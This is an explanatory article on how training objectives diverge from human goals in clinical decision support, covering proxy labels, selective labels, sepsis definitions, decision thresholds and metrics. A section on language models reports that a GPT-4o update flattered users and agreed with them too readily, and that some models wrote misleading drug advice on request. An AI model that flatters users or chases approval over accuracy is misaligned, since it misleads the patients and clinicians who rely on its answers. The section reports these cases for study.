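# Training objectives and human goals in safety-critical decision support

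## What the model is trained to do and what its user has to decide

Decision support is the use of a computer system to inform a person who then decides. Such a system might warn a nurse that a patient is likely to get worse, or give a caseworker a risk score for a family that somebody has reported. Many of these systems contain a model, a formula fitted to past cases that turns the known facts of a new case into a prediction. Developers fit the model by making one number, the training objective, as small as they can. This number is usually the average error on the past cases. The nurse and the caseworker, however, have to choose an action without knowing how things will turn out. Some mistakes would do far more damage than others, and someone may later ask them to justify the choice. A mismatch is any difference between what the training objective rewards and what the people who use the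 model or are affected by it need.

### Learning from past cases

The usual way to build a predictor from data is supervised learning. As Hardt and Recht explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), it starts from past cases with recorded outcomes. Each case has a set of facts, written $x$ (such as age, blood pressure and test results), and a label, written $y$, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. "Supervised" means only that the cases have these labels.

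The developers then choose a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong a single prediction is. Training searches a family of candidate functions for the function $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ past cases:

$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. ("Risk" is a technical term here for expected loss, and has no necessary connection with danger.)

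For example, a model might predict the chance that each of three past patients on a hospital ward would move to intensive care within a day. The label is 1 if the patient moved and 0 if the patient stayed. Two common loss functions are the squared difference between the prediction and the label, and the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

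| Patient | Prediction | Label | Squared loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | 0.415 |

Suppose a small change to the numbers inside the model would raise the prediction for C to 0.6 and for B to 0.3. B's prediction gets worse, but the average squared loss falls from 0.137 to 0.087, so the change is an improvement by the training objective. A common training method picks a case at random, adjusts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that case, and repeats this many times.

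Developers seldom minimise the number of wrong predictions directly, because the computation is too hard. Hardt and Recht note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every instance in reasonable time) even for simple linear rules. Developers instead minimise a substitute that a computer can handle, such as squared or logarithmic loss, and mostly find out by trial and error whether it works. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, describes the same goal of minimising expected loss, and adds that designers often choose a loss function so that the best possible model will have some property they want. The training objective is therefore already a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, before anyone has considered patients.

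A model can score well on past cases by memorising them. Developers therefore hold some cases out of training and measure the model's performance on those. The difference between performance on seen and unseen cases is the generalisation gap, and a large part of learning theory is about keeping it small. The theory usually assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The held-out cases also have the same kind of label as the training cases, so they share any faults in that label. A good test result is evidence that the model will keep doing what it did in training, but it doesn't show whether that was worth doing.

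### The parts of a decision

Hardt and Recht remark that predictions "only become useful when they are acted upon" after telling the story of Edmund Halley's life table. In 1693 Halley, an astronomer, used birth and death records from the city of Breslau to tabulate how many people of each age were alive there, which made it possible to estimate the odds of dying within the year. The English crown was then selling life annuities for fourteen times the yearly payout, a price too low for young buyers and too high for old ones. Halley's table supplied the odds, but turning them into a fair price required a further formula and someone who wanted to set a price.

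Decision theory has names for what comes after the prediction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a choice consists of acts, which are the things the person can do; states, which are the facts outside the person's control; and outcomes, which follow from an act and a state together. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the person does $A$:

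$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. (It is a theory of how people should choose, and a poor description of how they often do.)

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with the umbrella in hand is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The forecast and the walker's ranking of the outcomes are the same in both versions, and only the distances between the utilities have changed. However good the forecast, it could not determine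 the right choice until somebody supplied the utilities.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) adds one more part for people who get advice from a model, the signal. The signal is the information about the uncertain state, such as a model's prediction, that the person receives before choosing. In the paper's example, a traveller sees some facts about a flight and a model's forecast of delay, then decides whether to book it. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is delayed. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is delayed. Suppose the traveller, after seeing the forecast, puts the chance of a delay at 40%. Booking has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, and not booking has 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.02. The traveller should therefore not book, even though the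 flight will probably leave on time.

Hullman and colleagues also judge a choice by the information available when the person made it. Somebody who carries an umbrella because a reliable forecast predicted rain has made no mistake if the day stays dry. A model's test score, however, is based on comparing each prediction with what happened. That is reasonable over thousands of cases, but a doctor who has to defend a single decision will want to defend it using what was known at the time.

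The user also has to decide whose utilities to use. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe work on approving loans for solar panels in rural India. An applicant wants approval whatever the chance of repayment, the lender wants to approve only those who will probably repay, and society has an interest in not excluding people by gender or religion. The usual loss function reflects only the lender's interest. Adding the applicant's surname as an input improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points, so the training objective alone favored including it. But surnames in that part of India strongly indicate religion and caste, and using them made the results less fair.

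### Decision support, automation and safety

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two uses of a supervised model: turning its outputs into actions by decision theory, and giving information to a human decision-maker. Full automation needs only a model and a decision rule. The paper's 2018 journal version gives the example of a spam filter that discards any message the model rates as spam with more than a set level of confidence. In decision support, a person makes the decision instead of the rule.

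There are many degrees between the two. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) summarises a ten-level scale that runs from no computer assistance to a computer that decides everything and acts by itself. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) has twenty types, ten with a human decision-maker and ten with an AI one. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses fewer levels. Its Level 1 systems help people gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, "advanced automation", the human user may not be present. Decision support, as the term is used here, is close to Level 1, because the person makes the decision however much help the system gives. The category also matters in US law. A 2016 statute removed some decision-support software from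 the definition of a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the FDA, the US medical regulator.

The distinction between automated decisions and decision support matters for the training objective because an automated system cannot run until somebody has written its decision rule, including how certain a prediction must be before the system acts on it. With decision support, users can make that judgement without writing it down, so two users may apply different thresholds and not notice. "Decision support" also describes how the designers intended the system to be used, which may not be how people use it. If a caseworker has four minutes per file and follows every score, the decisions are in effect automated.

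Lipton pointed out that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. If the model fails only where people also fail, they can expect to lose nothing by handing control to it. If it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be some benefit to keeping a person in charge. Two models with the same average loss can differ in this way, so the test score is not enough to determine whether handing over control would be a loss.

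A setting is safety-critical when a failure can kill or seriously injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety more broadly, as the reduction of both the risk of harms and the epistemic uncertainty about them. They count an unwanted outcome as a harm once its severity for people passes some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle remedy. By this definition, parole decisions and medical treatment raise safety issues just as surgical robots do. The threshold is partly social. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens of deaths in commercial aviation.

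Minimising average loss serves only part of the user's goals at best. The loss is an abstract distance between a prediction and a label, and it doesn't measure loss of life or of quality of life. The average is also a poor guide to how a model handles unusual cases. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on a model to predict which IBM employees would resign, and they mention an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. A prediction for such a person rests almost entirely on assumptions built into the model, and the project used manual inspection as a safeguard. A company that places advertisements can tolerate occasional errors on unusual cases because it has billions of data points and cares about the average. A hospital ward sees far fewer people, and any of them may be unusual.

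### Lipton's mismatch thesis

By 2016 many researchers were describing their models as interpretable, meaning roughly that people could understand them, but they didn't agree on what the word meant or why interpretability was desirable. Lipton reviewed the reasons given for wanting it and found a common theme. He proposed that people demand interpretability when the formal objectives of supervised learning (predictive performance on a test set) don't match the real-world consequences of using the model.

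Lipton reasoned that anyone can compute the common metrics for any supervised model from only its predictions and the true labels, so people who have the score and still ask for an interpretation presumably want something the score leaves out. He gave the example of a hiring algorithm, which ought to serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, though developers cannot normally optimise ethics or legality directly. In medical research, another of his examples, the real aim may be to find causes, while a model can minimise error using correlations alone. He also noted that the world in which people use a model may differ from the one that produced its training data. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that if such goals were easy to write as functions, they might go into the objective, and "the problem would be considered solved".

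The loss that training minimises and the score that developers report on the test set may be different formulas, but the thesis applies to both, since neither usually depends on anything beyond predictions and labels. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made a related argument about incomplete problem statements in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.

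Lipton's thesis is about where the demand for interpretability comes from, not whether explanations meet it. He suggested that richer loss functions could narrow the gap between training objectives and human goals for some problems. He also limited his claim mainly to supervised learning and set aside reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. But he doubted that changing methods would help much with a goal like fairness, because reinforcement learning also needs a single well-defined number to maximise.

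### Four places where objective and goal can part

The training objective can differ from the human goal in the label it uses and how it weighs errors. It can also fail to account for the effect of acting on the prediction and for the person who receives the advice. A hypothetical hospital alert has all four problems. The hospital trains a model on past records to predict which ward patients will move to intensive care within a day, and the nurse's screen shows a warning whenever the predicted risk is high.

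- **The label.** The records show transfers, and transfers depend on free beds as well as on illness. A very sick patient who stayed on the ward because intensive care was full has the same label as one who was never in danger.
- **The weighing of errors.** A prediction of 0.4 for a patient who later moved adds exactly as much to the loss as a prediction of 0.6 for one who stayed. On the ward, a missed emergency may cost a life and a needless check costs ten minutes.
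- **The effect of acting.** A high score means that a transfer is likely. It leaves open whether calling a doctor now would prevent it, and for some patients nothing would.
- **The person who receives the advice.** The nurse has eleven other patients, may have noticed the same signs an hour ago, and cannot tell from "0.7" what set off the warning or what to do about it.

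## Choosing the outcome that the model learns to predict

The hospital with the ward alert used transfers to intensive care as its label because nobody had recorded which patients were in danger. Most developers have to choose a proxy for similar reasons. Neither training nor the test score will reveal a poor choice, since both normally use the same label.

### Comparing the label with the outcome

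A developer or buyer can examine the label before anyone trains a model:

1. Write down the outcome that matters without naming anything in the database. For the ward, it might be "patients who will come to serious harm unless someone treats them soon".
2. List the recorded outcomes that could serve as the label, and note what has to happen before each one enters the records. A transfer takes a sick patient, a doctor who notices and a free bed.
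3. Measure the outcome, or something closer to it, on a sample of cases, for instance by asking clinicians to read a few hundred charts. Compare each label with it over the whole sample, and then separately for each group of people whom the decisions will affect.

Comparing a proxy with the intended outcome across all cases can miss differences between groups. Suppose an insurer wants to offer a care programme to its sickest members and uses predicted spending as a proxy for sickness. It spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on one group of members and $1,600 on another, and the programme admits anyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000. A perfect cost predictor then admits the first group at four conditions (4 × $2,000) and the second at five (5 × $1,600). A member of the second group with four conditions has predicted spending of $6,400 and is not admitted, although an equally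 sick member of the first group is.

If each group has equal numbers of people with one, two, three, four, five and six conditions, the correlation between spending and number of conditions across all members is 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The programme still admits half of the first group and a third of the second, even though the model makes no prediction errors.

Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, an MIT lecture, writes the problem as a formula. Let $Y^*$ be the outcome that matters and $\tilde{Y}$ the label. The label can be right on average, $E[\tilde{Y}] = E[Y^*]$, and still be too low for one group and too high for another:

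$$E[\tilde{Y} - Y^* \mid \text{second group}] < 0 < E[\tilde{Y} - Y^* \mid \text{first group}]$$

In the example, average spending is $1,800 per condition. An analyst who converted spending into conditions at that rate would estimate 4.4 conditions for a first-group member who has four, and 3.6 for a second-group member who has four. The two errors cancel in the average. Autor points out that deleting group membership from the inputs doesn't remove the errors if the remaining inputs predict the group.

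### A care programme that used spending as a proxy for need

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, inputs and training label of one widely used model, which outside researchers can rarely get. The course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the paper in full.

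The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict total medical spending in the next. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients as candidates for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

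The model predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively for the median score. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and hypertension among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Sicker Black patients could cost the same as healthier White patients because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, mistrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour may explain the spending gap.

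A simulation measured the effect on admissions by replacing healthier White patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That result depends on using the number of medical conditions a patient has as the measure of need, and it doesn't estimate how much anybody would gain from the programme.

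The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all spending in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
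| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice among these labels nearly doubles the Black share of the group that gets help, but a manager who looked only at the first two columns might have considered any of them acceptable.

Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected little of this. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score level would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each level would have made it 26.9%.

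The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the label the model was trained to predict, to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Predicting spending made some sense, because the programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) generalise from cases like this one in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They argue that models trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect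 than other kinds.

Autor gives examples of proxies from outside medicine. Supervisors' ratings stand in for job performance, and arrests for crime. High-school test results stand in for good teaching, though they mostly reflect how rich the pupils' families are. Some proxies can be self-fulfilling. For example, people on low incomes get poor credit scores, so they pay higher interest, which makes their credit worse.

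Collecting more data about a disadvantaged group does not correct a faulty label, though it is a popular response to bias. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) damaged the training data of seven standard datasets in different ways and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Removing members of the disadvantaged group from training, even all of them, led to less discrimination than the literature had assumed. Changing that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones did more harm, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. However, the experiment treats the datasets' original labels as correct, which is doubtful for records such as reoffending.

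### Outcomes known only for people whom someone chose to test

Every patient in the Obermeyer study had a spending record, but in other settings the label exists only for some people because it depends on an earlier decision. A lender learns about repayment only from applicants it lent to, and a hospital confirms many diagnoses only in patients whom a doctor sent for a biopsy or scan. Researchers call these selective labels. The people with labels differ from the rest, often for reasons that are missing from the data.

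Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that a model trained on such labels can rank patients backwards. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms of the syndrome clearly but can be normal in others, such as unstable angina. Confirming the diagnosis requires catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart's arteries. Few patients undergo this procedure.

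A made-up example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose 10% of patients have a form of the disease that the ECG cannot detect, and this rate is the same for patients with normal and abnormal ECGs. Doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, but they test patients with a normal ECG mainly when something else worries them, such as the patient's description of the pain.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
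|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| Tested, with hidden disease | 80 | 95 |
| Tested, without it | 45 | 810 |
| Hidden disease among the tested | 64% | 10% |
| Hidden disease among the untested | 2% | 5% |

The ECG carries no information about the hidden disease, yet among tested patients a normal ECG goes with a much higher rate of it. A model that sees only the tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a danger sign. In the general formula, $\pi$ is the share of all patients with hidden disease, $a(x)$ is the chance that doctors test a patient who has ECG $x$ and the hidden disease, and $b(x)$ is the chance that they test one who has the same ECG without it. The odds of hidden disease among tested patients with that ECG are then

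$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

For the normal ECG, the odds are (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.80 / 0.05), or about 1.8 to 1, which corresponds to the 64% in the table. Disease that the ECG shows pushes the model in the right direction, so the ranking reverses only when the effect of selection is larger than the effect of the visible disease.

Schubert and colleagues found the reversal in emergency patients at a US hospital. They trained three ECG models on catheterised patients to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUCs were 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. In about 66,000 visits with neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the same models had AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48 for death or another major cardiac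 event within 30 days, which means the patients they ranked as safer were more likely to come to harm.

Performance depended on which form of the disease the model was trained to predict. The researchers used records from a hospital in Chongqing to train separate models on different forms, then applied them to the same untested US patients. A model trained on complete artery blockages, which tend to show on the ECG, had an AUC of 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina had an AUC of 0.31, and one trained on all forms together had 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

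The outcome for untested patients is a proxy, since people die or have heart attacks for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. The division between visible and hidden disease is also less clear in practice than in theory, since a model for one type of heart attack that can occur with a normal ECG was still useful, with an AUC of 0.68. Even so, all three original models would have passed a test on catheterised patients alone, but an emergency department would mostly use them on untested patients.

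### Labels that record what clinicians did

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. No single test shows when it starts, so researchers often build the label from hospital records. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient has sepsis if signs of organ failure appear around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, "suspected infection" means that a clinician ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics, so the label depends partly on what clinicians did. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected gets the same label as a patient without sepsis. A model can also score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection, which doesn't help the doctor.

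In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Its inputs included antibiotic orders. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that an outside evaluation by Wong and others found an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside evaluations.

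Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can tune it to their own records, and two large evaluations appeared in 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Version 2 had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat version 1 at every site. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood lactate test, which they treated as the first sign of suspected sepsis, the AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model caught a case, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

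The study left out some hard cases. Hospitals follow Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases at the four sites. Wong and colleagues also report that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, so a hospital that reads about "the Epic sepsis model" needs to know which version it has.

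*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment and thereby change which patients were labeled as having sepsis. The researchers applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same patients.

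| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model training | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Two and a half times as many cases meet one definition of sepsis as meet another, so a model's accuracy at detecting sepsis depends on the definition, even within one hospital system.

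For Sepsis-3, counting only predictions made before the order for cultures or antibiotics left the AUC unchanged, but counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The lactate cutoff also raised a second measure, which reflects the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, from 0.24 to 0.38. The fall in AUC is hard to interpret because dropping predictions probably changed the mix of patients as well as the model's task.

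Together, the two evaluations suggest that version 2 does more than repeat clinicians' suspicions, at least at these hospitals. They cannot show whether it finds patients whose sepsis nobody ever suspected, because under Sepsis-3 those patients count as healthy and alerts for them count as false alarms.

### Language models and the approval of raters

Some doctors now get advice from a language model, which answers questions in prose. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then usually show raters pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer each rater prefers. From these choices they fit a second model that gives every answer a score $r$, typically with this loss for each pair:

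$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other})\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability, so the loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. They also reward answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so approval is only part of the target. Approval is a proxy for good medical advice, because a rater can easily judge whether an answer is clear and agreeable but may not know whether the dose is right.

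OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited this behaviour.

In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour in medicine. They asked five language models to write advice that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs, such as telling people to avoid Tylenol and take acetaminophen. The models had the knowledge to spot the mistake, but some complied with every request. The models refused more often when the prompt allowed refusal and reminded them to recall the facts first, and further training also helped. The experiment doesn't separate the effect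 of raters' approval from that of training models to follow instructions.

A study of university admissions measured more directly how a model takes over the leanings of the people who score its training cases. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of $b$ points. Models trained on the altered scores saw the text of each application as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The inputs did not include gender. By the study's formula, rewriting an application to present a man instead of a woman changes the predicted score by about

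$$-0.67 + 2b \times 0.912$$

The first term is a slight preference for women that the models had without the alteration. The 0.912 measures how strongly the embeddings reveal gender, and a value of 0 would mean that the models could not pick up the raters' bias at all. With $b = 1$, the same application scores about 1.2 points higher when the applicant is presented as a man. With $b = 2.5$, almost no women remained in the top fifth.

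Anyone who approves a language model for medical advice can apply the same check as for any other label. Clinicians score a sample of answers for correctness, other raters say which answers they prefer, and the approver compares the two sets of judgements by type of question and type of patient.

### Remedies and the assumptions they need

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that a developer can fix a biased label by training on a better one, without a new statistical method. This is the most direct remedy, and the 84% reduction is good evidence for it. The remedy assumes that a better measure exists and is about equally good for every group. A count of chronic conditions includes only the conditions that a doctor diagnosed, so people who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The blood tests in the study agreed with the count, which is reassuring, but those results exist only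 for patients whose tests someone ordered.

Using several labels makes a developer less dependent on any one of them. Training one model per label and comparing who reaches the top of each list takes little work, and it shows how much the choice of label affects the ranking. Combining labels into an index requires someone to set the weights, which means judging what the programme is for. An index also helps only if the labels have different faults. Three labels that all depend on access to doctors will share the errors that come from unequal access. For heart disease, it was useful instead to split a broad label into the forms that an ECG can show and those it may not.

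Other methods keep the faulty label and correct for it by giving some cases more weight or adjusting the loss for each group. Isley and colleagues object that these corrections rest on strong assumptions about how the bias entered the labels. In the insurance example, the insurer could correct the labels by multiplying the second group's spending by 1.25. But it can work out that factor only from a count of conditions, which it could use as the training label instead. The factor may also depend on how illness is measured. In the Obermeyer study, the racial gap in spending was $1,801 when the researchers held the number of conditions constant, and $1,144 when they held the particular illnesses constant. Kusner and Loftus, in an article that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, add that many different causal accounts can fit the same data. A developer therefore needs experiments or expert knowledge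 to decide which correction is right.

One way to correct for selective labels is to weight tested patients so that they also represent similar patients whom nobody tested. A tested patient who had a 20% chance of being tested counts four times (0.8 / 0.2). In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the ECG left the AUC among untested patients at 0.38. Weights that also used the other clinical signs behind the doctors' decisions raised it to 0.64. Training only on disease that the ECG can show also raised it to 0.64, but the predicted probabilities were less accurate. Weighting therefore needs a record of everything that influenced the decision to test, and doctors rarely write all of that down. Whatever the method, developers also need to check the model on untested people, using an outcome recorded for everyone, such as death.

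Developers can also leave the label alone and restrict the model's inputs. Deleting names and pronouns often fails because other details still reveal the applicant's group. Isley and colleagues instead had a language model score each application on hundreds of expert-written criteria, such as grades in particular courses, and trained their models on those scores alone. These models admitted stronger groups of students with smaller differences between men and women. The method works to the extent that the criteria cover what matters and don't favour one group. The experiment also used a simple, known form of bias that the researchers had added.

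Sometimes none of these assumptions is believable. Kusner and Loftus treat it as a warning sign when a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly everything in the data, and advise against an algorithmic solution in such cases. A hospital that still uses an imperfect label can at least name the score after what the label measures. A doctor who sees "predicted spending" instead of "health risk" has a reason to ask whether the patient is sicker than the bills suggest.

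## Setting the costs of errors, the threshold and the measure of success

Even with a better label, the hospital still has to set the ward alert's threshold, the predicted risk above which the nurse gets a warning. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to check a patient who turns out to be fine.

### Deriving the threshold

The usual derivation comes from Pauker and Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out its steps. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has the condition. Acting or not acting then leads to one of four outcomes, each with its own utility:

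| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
| Do not act | $U_3$ | $U_4$ |

Acting has an expected utility of $pU_1 + (1-p)U_2$, and not acting has $pU_3 + (1-p)U_4$. Acting is therefore better when

$$p\,(U_1 - U_3) > (1-p)\,(U_4 - U_2)$$

The difference $U_1 - U_3$ is what a patient with the condition loses if nobody acts, which is the harm of a missed case. The difference $U_4 - U_2$ is the harm of a false alert. The two sides are equal at the threshold:

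$$p^* = \frac{\text{harm of a false alert}}{\text{harm of a false alert} + \text{harm of a missed case}}$$

If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Only the ratio matters, so the staff can set the threshold by saying how many needless checks they would accept to catch one emergency, without putting a price on a life.

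The harm of missing a case is only the harm that treatment would have prevented, so a more effective treatment lowers the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, it would be worth taking at a risk of 5% or more. Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's own values to the calculation. For someone who minds the side effect twice as much as the heart attack, the threshold doubles.

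For cases where a doctor can also order a further test, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats at once above the higher one, and tests in between.

Developers often pick a threshold by a statistical rule, such as the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of events the model flags) and specificity (the share of non-events it does not flag). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that this rule treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, but clinicians from different countries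 gave values from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

The formula for $p^*$ requires the score to be a calibrated probability. In a validation study of 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. If a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the formula gives a threshold of 10%. In the study, the threshold with the least total harm under that weighting was a predicted risk of 6%, probably because women with that score had a higher actual risk.

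### What the common measures leave out

| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of cases on the correct side of the threshold | Which kind of error is worse |
| Log loss | How close the predicted probabilities are to what happened, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes | Which thresholds anyone will use |
| AUC | How well the model ranks cases | Whether the probabilities are right, and what errors cost |
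| Calibration | Whether about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome | Whether the model can tell patients apart |

A model that gives every patient the average risk can be perfectly calibrated but useless. AUC, in contrast, doesn't measure calibration. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten leaves the AUC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order. A man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would then hear that his risk was 4%, and he would probably turn down a biopsy. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful.

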